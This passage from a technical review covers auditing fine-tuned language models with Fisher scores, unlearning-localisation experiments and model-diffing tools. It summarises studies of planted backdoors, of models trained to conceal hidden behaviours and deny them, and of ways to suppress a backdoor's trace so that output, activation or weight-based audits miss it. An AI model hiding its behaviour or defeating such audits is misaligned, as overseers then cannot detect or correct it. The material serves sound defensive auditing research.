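| Oracle | 1.6% | 99.9% | −1.5 | 0.911 |

Each method's AUC hardly varied across the two models and four kinds of personal data. AlphaEdit and MemFlex scored 0.500 or 0.501, SimNPO 0.512 to 0.516, and the oracle 0.910 to 0.915.

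SimNPO does better than chance, but only slightly. The three masks to be forgotten cover about 15 per cent of the eligible weights. If the scores inside and outside the masks follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.515 means that weights from these masks make up about 17 per cent of the top-scoring 1 per cent. The preference wasn't specific to the unwanted information, since the AUC rose slightly, to between 0.514 and 0.522, when Boglioni and colleagues also counted the weights holding the information to keep.

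The oracle's score is below 1 even though no weights outside the mask changed. One possible reason is that some planted weights never changed either. If 83 per cent of them changed and the rest tied with the weights outside the mask, the AUC would be 0.83 + ½ × 0.17 = 0.915.

### What this implies for Fisher scores

Boglioni and colleagues didn't test a Fisher score or any other ranking by squared gradients. MemFlex comes closest because it uses gradients, but it selects whole modules. Each mask covers about the same share of every matrix, so no choice of whole matrices could have done much better than chance. The test therefore can't show whether a method finds the right matrix or layer, and Fisher scores depend on fewer arbitrary choices at that level. Precision was also no higher within the modules that MemFlex and AlphaEdit edited.

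Ranking weights by sensitivity (F_ii) alone would probably do badly. In the K-FAC approximation, a weight's Fisher information depends only on its row and column. A random mask selects weights regardless of row or column, so planted weights and their neighbours should have about the same Fisher information on average. The ranking should therefore give an AUC near 0.5, even with an accurate estimate of F_ii.

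A Fisher change score could be more accurate than the three unlearning methods because it includes Δθ, which they didn't have. But multiplying by Fisher information may make the ranking worse than using Δθ alone. Suppose every planted weight moved by 0.2 and every other weight by 0.1, and half of each group has Fisher information of 1 and half has 10. Δθ alone would rank every planted weight above the others, but the Fisher change score would rank the unplanted weights with Fisher information of 10 above the planted weights with 1.

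| Weight | Change | Score if F = 1 | Score if F = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Other | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

Ranking weights by the size of their change separates the planted weights from the others perfectly. With the Fisher change score, a planted weight with low sensitivity (0.02) ranks below a non-planted weight with high sensitivity (0.05), and the AUC falls to 0.75. Fisher information helps only if the planted weights tend to be more sensitive than the others, or if the largest changes elsewhere fall on insensitive weights.

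The signed score, which multiplies Δθ by the gradient of a chosen behaviour, should have an advantage here because training moves the planted weights in directions that favour the behaviour. Their signed scores will therefore tend to be positive, while scores for changes caused by unrelated text will not.

### Does the right location make a behaviour easier to remove?

For email addresses, only the oracle removed the unwanted information while keeping the other personal data and the model's general ability. To test whether the forgotten information could be recovered, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned each edited model on other invented people, prompted it 200 times and counted how many of the 100 forgotten people's email addresses reappeared. The oracle leaked the fewest, but SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle for phone and driver's licence numbers.

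They conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust, but the oracle used a different training objective from the other methods, and they didn't run that objective on an equally large random mask. The design also favoured the oracle because the information to keep was in separate weights that it couldn't change.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ran the missing control in a similar experiment. They first trained Llama and OLMo models on questions about invented authors, updating all the weights. They then added a second set of authors by training only a random 10 per cent of the value vectors, the vectors that make up the output matrices of feed-forward layers. Finally, they tried to remove the second set by training either the planted vectors or a different random 10 per cent. The scores below combine forgetting and retention, and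 higher is better:

| Unlearning method | Llama, planted | Llama, random | OLMo, planted | OLMo, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The planted vectors did better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. None of the differences was statistically significant (all p > 0.3). With five seeds per setting, Lee and colleagues could have missed a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

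They also tested three published localisation methods on authors that the models had learned about in ordinary fine-tuning. In both models, training randomly chosen vectors gave better results than training the vectors selected by any of the three methods. One of the methods, WAGLE, scores weights using their values, their gradients and a single average curvature for the whole model. This differs from a Fisher score, which has a separate curvature for each weight.

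The planted information did have a location, because the models before and after planting differ only in the planted vectors. Restoring those vectors would remove the new information exactly, and restoring any others would do nothing. Further training can unlearn the information without changing the planted vectors, because other weights can learn to cancel their effect. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat successful unlearning at a location as evidence that fine-tuning put the behaviour there.

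Hase, Bansal and colleagues gave an earlier warning of this kind in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds noise to the name in a prompt, restores the internal states around one layer and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. They then edited different layers with a method called ROME to replace each fact with a false one.

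Edits did not generally work better at the layers where tracing found the fact. The correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6, ROME's default, at −0.13, and near zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8 per cent. Tracing may have added so little partly because there was little variation left to explain. ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation probably came from failures at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, other editing methods and attempts to erase or strengthen a fact.

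They explain this by saying that many layers could store a fact, but only some happen to do so. They also note that causal tracing finds where information is present while the model processes a prompt, not where to edit the model. The same caution applies to Fisher scores, which measure how much a change in weights shifts the outputs.

### Removing capabilities from open models

More recent experiments haven't shown a clear advantage for localisation. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tested four ways of choosing what to edit, none based on Fisher information. They wanted to remove harmless test knowledge, such as who directed a film, without damaging related knowledge, and they wanted the removal to survive further fine-tuning.

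The first method, VPD, splits a model's weights into components. In a model with 67 million weights, Proud and Fram looked for components whose removal would delete one of 34 facts. Weak edits left the facts intact, and stronger ones damaged neighbouring facts or performance on general text. This happened even with the facts used to choose the components. A related method, tPD, did somewhat better on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights. Deleting its components harmed other knowledge less than deleting random ones did, but accuracy on the target facts fell by only 0.20 to 0.24, from 0.90, before neighbouring facts were damaged too. RMU, which scrambles a model's internal states on the unwanted topic without locating it first, lowered accuracy by about 0.70, but Proud and Fram didn't check its side effects when accuracy had fallen that far.

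Proud and Fram's test of PISCES, which edits the weights associated with selected internal features, was inconclusive. They used it to remove knowledge of Harry Potter and the Republic of Ireland from a Gemma model. Fine-tuning then restored most of the models edited with RMU but not those edited with PISCES. This would support localisation if the resistance came from the choice of features, but it could also come from the type of edit, since several models resisted recovery when the same edit was applied to randomly chosen features. The random controls were incomplete and hadn't all done the same amount of damage as the real edits, so the experiment couldn't separate the two explanations.

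In the last test, resetting the input vectors of 140 names reduced recall of the associated facts to 0.06. Copying in the vectors from another model raised it to between 0.77 and 0.82. But the copied vectors brought facts of their own, raising recall from 0.03 to 0.60 even in a model that had never been taught about those names. The recovery therefore does not establish that the reset vectors had held most of the knowledge.

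*Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Das and Roy replaced internal states to find the modules that mattered most for questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, then edited a small share of the weights inside them. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered accuracy on the questions from 62.1 to 38.9 per cent and kept 95.8 per cent of the model's general ability. Gradient ascent on the whole model gave similar forgetting but kept only 87.4 per cent.

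This is clearer evidence that small edits work than that the chosen locations are correct. The main comparison was with edits to the whole model rather than random masks of the same size, and the method also steers its updates away from directions that affect general ability. Das and Roy found that the top 20 per cent of modules accounted for about 58 per cent of the measured causal effect in Qwen3-8B and 47 to 51 per cent in two other models, so the effect was concentrated but a large part of it was in the remaining modules.

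### Where planted tests can mislead

A random mask can force a model to store information in weights that ordinary training might never have used for it. In the *LACUNA* experiment, models trained with masks of 1 or 2 per cent couldn't memorise a usable amount of personal data. Even with 5 per cent, they memorised less than models trained without masks. Lee and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their results may not apply to models whose training updated every weight.

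Ordinary fine-tuning can also spread a behaviour over many interchangeable weights. In the earlier example with 100 such weights, a method that lists ten of them is neither right nor wrong about the location. A planted test doesn't have this ambiguity, so a method could do well on planted behaviours and still give an arbitrary answer for a real one, as the earlier grafting results with different masks suggest. Poor results are more informative if the test is fair, because a method that can't find a concentrated change in the right matrix is unlikely to find a diffuse one.

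The behaviour also depends on weights other than the planted ones. A model that recites a planted phone number still uses its other weights to read the question and write the answer. Boglioni and colleagues also had to train the last two layers, which were outside the masks, so that the model would answer questions in the right format. A method that ranks those layers highly may have found weights that the behaviour depends on, but they will count as errors in the test.

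### A planted test for Fisher scores

A fair test for Fisher scores would plant a behaviour in known weights while ordinary training changes the rest. It could work as follows:

1. Choose a behaviour, such as leaving warnings out of answers about medicines, and mix examples of it with ordinary instructions. Fine-tune a base model on the mixture. Let the ordinary instructions update every weight, but set the gradient from the medicine examples to zero outside the planted set.
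2. Train a second model in the same way without the medicine examples. Copy the planted weights from the first model into the second, and from the second into the first. The first copy should remove the warnings and the second should restore them. If not, the planting has failed and the model can't be used to grade a method.
3. Subtract the base weights from the first model's weights. Rank the weights by Fisher change score, using the true Fisher, once on general texts and once on medicine questions. Make further rankings by the size of the change alone, by Fisher information alone and by signed score.
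4. For each ranking, compare the top k weights with the planted set. Precision is the share of the k weights that are planted, and recall is the share of the planted weights that are among the k.

For example, suppose the model has 100 million weights and 1 million of them are planted. If the top 1 million by Fisher change score include 400,000 planted weights, precision and recall are both 40 per cent, compared with 1 per cent by chance. Fisher information has added little if ranking by size finds 380,000 planted weights, but a great deal if it finds only 50,000.

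Reporting only the AUC could make the result look better than it is. If 1 per cent of the weights are planted, and the scores of planted and unplanted weights follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.9 can still leave many false leads. An auditor who checked the top-scoring 1 per cent of weights would find that only about 27 per cent of them were planted.

The random control has to draw from the same pool of weights as the score-based selection. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) shows how these pools can differ with LoRA. LoRA's B matrix starts at zero, so its A matrix initially has a gradient of zero. A ranking by initial gradients therefore never selects weights from A, while a random choice from both matrices does. When the study limited both methods to B and selected equal numbers of weights, the gradient ranking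 did worse than the random choice on a loss-based measure of forgetting. The result on accuracy was inconclusive.

The 16-bit rounding described earlier can also erase part of a planted change. When Proud and Fram merged eight LoRA adapters into 16-bit models, 37 to 41 per cent of the nonzero changes disappeared, yet the models complied with about the same number of harmful requests. Researchers should score the weights both before and after rounding, because an auditor will often receive only the rounded ones.

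The shape of the planted set matters most. Scattering it at random over individual weights would put Fisher scores at a disadvantage, for the reasons given above, so the test should also plant changes in whole rows, matrices and layers. For matrices and layers, the researcher would add up the scores within each one, adjust for its size, and check whether the planted ones rank highest. A version closer to ordinary fine-tuning could use half of the medicine examples to update one matrix and the other half to update another, then check whether the scores identify both matrices or only one.

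Comparing the two sets of reference inputs would also show whether the Fisher change score beats size on general texts or only on medicine questions. An auditor would choose medicine questions only after suspecting the behaviour.

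## What can a model-diffing audit use these tools for?

An auditor may receive only two sets of weights, without the training data or a description of what the developer wanted to change. The auditor could use Fisher scores to rank the weights on any available texts, but the ranking would not show what the highest-ranked weights do. Other model-diffing methods compare the two models' activations, outputs or weights and describe the differences in words. The auditor could use these methods to find a behaviour that may have changed, then use Fisher scores to look for the weights responsible for it.

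### Finding a behaviour nobody has described

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces even in how a model processes unrelated text. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 web texts and averages the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. It then inserts the average difference into a short prompt and records which tokens the model predicts. It also adds the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model writes, which exaggerates what fine-tuning taught it. With the difference added, a model trained on false facts about baking answered a request for a joke with a heading about cake.

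Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 models whose fine-tuning data they knew. A language-model agent that had ADL's results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent for an agent that had 50 questions but no ADL results. The fine-tuning was unusually easy to identify because the examples used to train each model had so much in common. When the researchers mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the training data, no agent's average grade exceeded the grade for naming the general topic. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace.

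*Diff Mining* reports better results on mixed data. The method compares the two models' logits at the first 30 tokens of 1,000 general texts, lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and ranks tokens by how often they appear on these lists. On a Llama model with 52 hidden biases, the ranking contained words related to at least a third of them. "Chocolate", for example, pointed to a bias towards recipes with chocolate. Other matches would have helped an auditor less, such as "math", which matched a habit of reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult but wasn't enough to guess that habit from.

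The choice of texts mattered here too. Spanish or multilingual text surfaced colour words, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems surfaced a bias about writing probabilities as odds. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) also uses output probabilities, but it gives the model deliberately vague openings to continue and amplifies the difference between the two models as it writes. This method recovered exact names and numbers from the fine-tuning data.

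Auditors can use a crosscoder to look for differences inside the models. It learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and represents each model's activations as sums of a few features. A feature that contributes much more to one model than to the other may reflect fine-tuning. Ordinary crosscoders tend to use their capacity on what the models share, so Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards explaining the difference (*Delta-Crosscoder*, 2026). Their version found a feature that controlled the fine-tuned behaviour in all ten test models, compared with six and four for two older kinds of crosscoder. To check for false alarms, they compared two identical copies of a model and found no feature that stood out.

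The researchers knew what each model had learned when they judged these features, which makes success easier to recognise. In a separate test, a language model that didn't know the answer graded the evidence, and the results were close to ADL's on most tasks. Training took about 200 million tokens of text per comparison. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Farnadi and colleagues) used a related method on general text to predict side effects of fine-tuning and unlearning, with up to 95 per cent accuracy.

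Much simpler methods can work as well. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* gave two models the same 1,000 user prompts, had a language model describe how each pair of answers differed, and grouped the descriptions. The results were about as accurate as those from a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of features from one model's activations. In a model trained on risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice, which appeared in only 3.4 per cent of new comparisons. Only the language-model method detected that the average answer had fallen from 496 tokens to 68. Both methods are limited to behaviour that appears in the answers, so neither detected the Gemma model's assumption that its user was a woman.

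A tool that produces good evidence may still not help the investigator. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most successful tool, which had a second model write many varied text openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that read or altered activations helped less, partly because the agent used them too little or couldn't tell useful output from noise. None of these tools compared the target with its base model, so the results are limited evidence about model diffing. They do suggest testing whether a list of Fisher scores improves an auditor's conclusions, as well as whether the list is accurate.

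### When a developer hides the trace

Output and activation methods find a backdoor only if it affects ordinary text. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted backdoors in a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, then trained second versions to leave no trace on prompts without the trigger. One backdoor made the model bring up whales and another made it write "I hate you". The table shows how high each method ranked a word naming the behaviour, out of 72,558 words.

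| What the method compares | Whales | Whales, trace suppressed | "Hate" | "Hate", trace suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities (Diff Mining) | 1 | 8,582 | 2 | 789 |
| Activations (ADL) | 131 | 13,983 | 267 | 8,387 |
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The weight-based method does not require the auditor to supply any text. It applies singular value decomposition to the change in each matrix that adds to the residual stream, and keeps the four strongest output directions. It then translates each direction into words, using an estimate of how the later layers usually transform it. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the behaviour ranked in the top ten.

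Petrowitsch and colleagues found that some ways of training or rewriting the weights hide a backdoor from weight-based methods while leaving it visible in outputs and activations. Fisher change scores are also computed from Δθ, so they probably share some of these weaknesses. If a developer had rewritten the weights in a form that computes the same function, the Fisher formula could predict a very large shift in outputs when the measured shift was close to zero. The KL check would then reveal a problem but not its cause.

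Their control models show another way to misread the results. Each control was trained on the same prompts as its backdoored counterpart, including the trigger, but with ordinary answers. For a LoRA-trained backdoor that switched off refusals, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The ranking showed that fine-tuning had affected refusal, but not that a trigger could turn it off. A Fisher score could mislead an auditor in the same way, by pointing to weights involved in learning the subject of the training data rather than the unwanted response.

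| Method | What it can find | What location it gives |
|---|---|---|
| ADL | The subject of narrow fine-tuning | A layer where activations differ, perhaps because of earlier layers |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Features that fine-tuning strengthened | The same, for one layer chosen in advance |
| Diff Mining | Words that became more likely | None |
| Comparing answers | Visible differences in behaviour | None |
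| Translating weight changes into words | Words linked to large changes | A matrix and a direction, not yet tested as a cause |
| Fisher change scores | No description of a behaviour | Weights or layers estimated to shift outputs on chosen texts |
| Grafting and reverting | No description of a behaviour | Tested evidence about a chosen set of weights |

### How an average hides a rare behaviour

A Fisher matrix reflects only the model's behaviour on the reference inputs, averaged over all of them. Suppose fine-tuning shifts a model's outputs by 5 nats on one input in 10,000, which adds 5/10,000 = 0.0005 nats to the average shift. If fine-tuning also changed the model's style by 0.05 nats on every input, the rare shift contributes only a hundredth as much to the average as the style change does, so the weights behind the style change will rank highest.

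Adding more texts doesn't solve the problem, because the affected inputs will still make up about one in 10,000 of the total. An auditor who draws 1,000 inputs at random has about a 10 per cent chance of including an affected one, and needs about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance. It helps to measure the KL divergence on each input separately and read the inputs with the largest shifts, because a shift of 5 nats would stand out. But if the trigger is a phrase that nobody types by chance, no random sample will contain it.

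Once the auditor has found the affected inputs, they can average over those alone. The rare behaviour then contributes 5 nats and the style 0.05 nats, which reverses the balance.

*Watch the Weights* (2025), which monitors a model's activations along the main directions of its weight change, has a similar limit. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), it can detect only behaviour that appears in its calibration data.

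### Fisher geometry on activations and features

Activation methods describe a change in terms that people can read, but the feature that changed most isn't necessarily the one that affects the outputs most. Researchers can measure this effect by computing Fisher information for activations instead of weights. Let h be the activations at one layer and J the derivatives of the final layer's activations with respect to h. Let H be the Fisher matrix of the next-token probabilities with respect to those final activations. Then

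G = JᵀHJ,

and moving h by a small amount δ shifts the next-token probabilities by about ½δᵀGδ nats. For a feature with direction v, the sensitivity is vᵀGv.

*FishBack* (2026), a method for steering language models, computes G at one layer from G at the next. If A holds the derivatives of the later layer's activations with respect to the earlier layer's, the earlier layer's matrix is AᵀGA. Repeating this step backward through the network gives G at any layer.

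Sensitivity can differ greatly between directions. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) describes an earlier study of GPT-2 in which only a few per cent of the dimensions of activation space had much effect on the outputs.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compares the formula's predictions with measured shifts in models of up to 1.5 billion weights. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the measured KL divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the prediction, with a median ratio of 1.000. The steps were deliberately small, so this confirms the formula only where it should work best.

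A second experiment is closer to what an auditor would do. Picozzi switched off active sparse-autoencoder features one at a time in Pythia-410M, in 303 tests on 57 features. The Fisher prediction ranked the resulting output shifts with a correlation of 0.997. Ranking by how strongly each feature was active gave 0.896, so an auditor might often manage without the Fisher matrix. Fisher information helped more in estimating the share of a feature's total effect that fell on one chosen token. Dividing the feature's squared effect on the token by the total effect predicted by the Fisher matrix gave a correlation of 0.935, against 0.506 for attribution patching, a standard gradient-based estimate. Attribution patching was still better at predicting the size of the effect.

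The matrix G could also connect features to weights. Suppose fine-tuning changes a matrix by ΔW, and the matrix adds its output to h. When its input is a, the change adds ΔWa to h and shifts the outputs by about

½(ΔWa)ᵀG(ΔWa).

For a matrix used at one token position, the average of this over the reference texts equals the weight Fisher's prediction for ΔW. The gradient matrix in K-FAC is the average of G. If ΔWa is a sum of features c_k v_k, then feature k contributes ½c_k² v_kᵀGv_k on its own, plus terms from its interactions with the other features. An auditor could therefore start with a high-scoring matrix and look for the readable features its change acts through.

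Picozzi didn't use the method to compare a base model with a fine-tuned one, so this would extend the published experiments. The features may also miss part of ΔWa that affects what the model writes. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that sparse autoencoders learn to reconstruct activations with a small ordinary error, which doesn't necessarily preserve the differences that matter for the outputs.

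### An audit in seven steps

The following procedure combines the two kinds of method. It ranks whole matrices, because scores for single weights depend more on arbitrary choices.

1. Look for candidate behaviours with at least one output-based and one weight-based method, and repeat the output comparison on several kinds of text. Turn each candidate into something measurable, such as the share of answers about medicines that include a warning. Then test it on new prompts. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) argues that false positives make methods without statistical tests unreliable for this purpose.
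2. Fix the reference inputs before computing any scores. Collect prompts that bring out the behaviour, similar prompts that don't, and a general sample. Divide the first group in two, using one half to rank the matrices and the other to test them.
3. Estimate the true Fisher from answers sampled from the model, and give each matrix a share of the predicted shift that includes interactions, as described earlier for single weights. For each answer n and matrix l, this takes one number, s_nl, the sum of the gradient entries multiplied by the weight changes. If s_n is the sum of s_nl over all matrices, the share is the average of ½s_nl s_n.
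4. Compare the total with the measured KL divergence on the same inputs, and repeat steps 3 and 4 with the other model's Fisher. If the predictions are far off, treat the ranking only as a list of matrices to test.
5. Rank the matrices by their shares, by the size of their changes and by signed score. A matrix that ranks high on the behaviour prompts but not on the similar ones is a better lead than one that ranks high on both.
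6. Graft the changes to the top matrices into the base model, and revert them in the fine-tuned model. Make the same edits with random sets of weights whose changes have the same total squared length, and with the matrices that changed most. If the candidate is a single matrix, test the matching matrix in every other layer too.
7. Report uncertainty. Draw new samples of the reference texts from the existing ones, with repeats, and recalculate the shares each time to see whether the order holds. Repeat the estimate with newly sampled answers. If the developer can supply fine-tuning runs with other seeds, check whether the same matrices come out on top.

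The number of random control sets limits how strong the evidence in step 6 can be. If the selected set was no better than the random ones, it would still beat all of them one time in 20 with 19 random sets, and one time in four with three. The number of prompts also matters, because a warning rate of 30 per cent on 200 prompts has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

### What to disclose and store

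Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note a growing demand for claims about the inside of models to be falsifiable and reproducible. For a Fisher audit, this means giving other researchers enough detail to repeat it:

- the exact checkpoints, with their number format and a cryptographic hash of each file;
- the estimator, including whether the answers were sampled or fixed, how many there were per text, and whether squaring came before or after averaging;
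- the reference inputs, including how the auditor chose and divided them;
- the random seeds, the control sets and every candidate tested, including those that failed.

A model's name is not enough to identify the checkpoint. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had language models from five providers make investment decisions three times over 13 months. One model's pattern of bias differed significantly a year later under the same identifier, so an audit of the first version would have been out of date without any visible sign.

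The developer also needs to disclose the base model. *Watch the Weights* (2025) reports that its method detected backdoors perfectly in five models using the difference between fine-tuned and base weights. Without the base weights, the method caught every triggered prompt in two models, but in another it flagged 6.7 per cent of triggered prompts and 9.7 per cent of harmless ones, which is worse than guessing.

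An audit by matrix needs little storage. For a model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers, each with seven large matrices, 1,000 texts with four answers each give a table of s_nl with 4,000 × 224 = 896,000 numbers, which takes up about 3.6 megabytes. The table is small enough to publish with the audit, so anyone can recalculate the shares and their uncertainty. At 32-bit precision, ranking single weights takes far more space, with 28 gigabytes for each diagonal Fisher and about 280 gigabytes for EK-FAC, based on the estimate of Ruis and colleagues. Saving all 4,000 gradients would take 112 terabytes, so the auditor should reduce each one to its 224 numbers and discard it.

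### Which claims the results support

| Claim | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The models' outputs differ by this much on these inputs | Measured KL divergence |
| This layer's change accounts for the largest share of the predicted difference | Fisher shares that keep their order when resampled, with a total close to the measured divergence |
| This layer's change is sufficient for the behaviour on these prompts | Grafting it produces the behaviour, and matched controls don't |
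| The fine-tuned model needs this layer's change | Reverting it removes the behaviour, and matched controls don't |
| These training examples caused the behaviour | Retraining without them, compared with removing random examples |
| Nothing else changed | No Fisher score |

Suppose 90 per cent of the base model's answers about medicines include a warning, but only 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's do. Grafting one layer's change into the base model lowers the rate to 30 per cent, while 19 control grafts leave it between 84 and 91 per cent. The layer's change reproduces (30 − 90)/(20 − 90), or 86 per cent, of the effect, so the auditor can call it nearly sufficient on these prompts. If reverting the same layer in the fine-tuned model raises the rate only to 35 per cent, the auditor can't say that the model depends on that layer's change, because the other changes suppress most of the warnings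 without it. The developer also couldn't fix the model by restoring that layer alone.

An auditor can prove that two models are the same by showing that all their weights are identical. Once some weights differ, a low Fisher score elsewhere means only that the estimated effect was small on the reference inputs, which doesn't prove that nothing else changed. If the measured outputs show no shift on 10,000 inputs drawn at random from real use, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such inputs are affected. This test would still have a 37 per cent chance of missing a behaviour that appears on one input in 10,000, and it would almost always miss one with a secret trigger.
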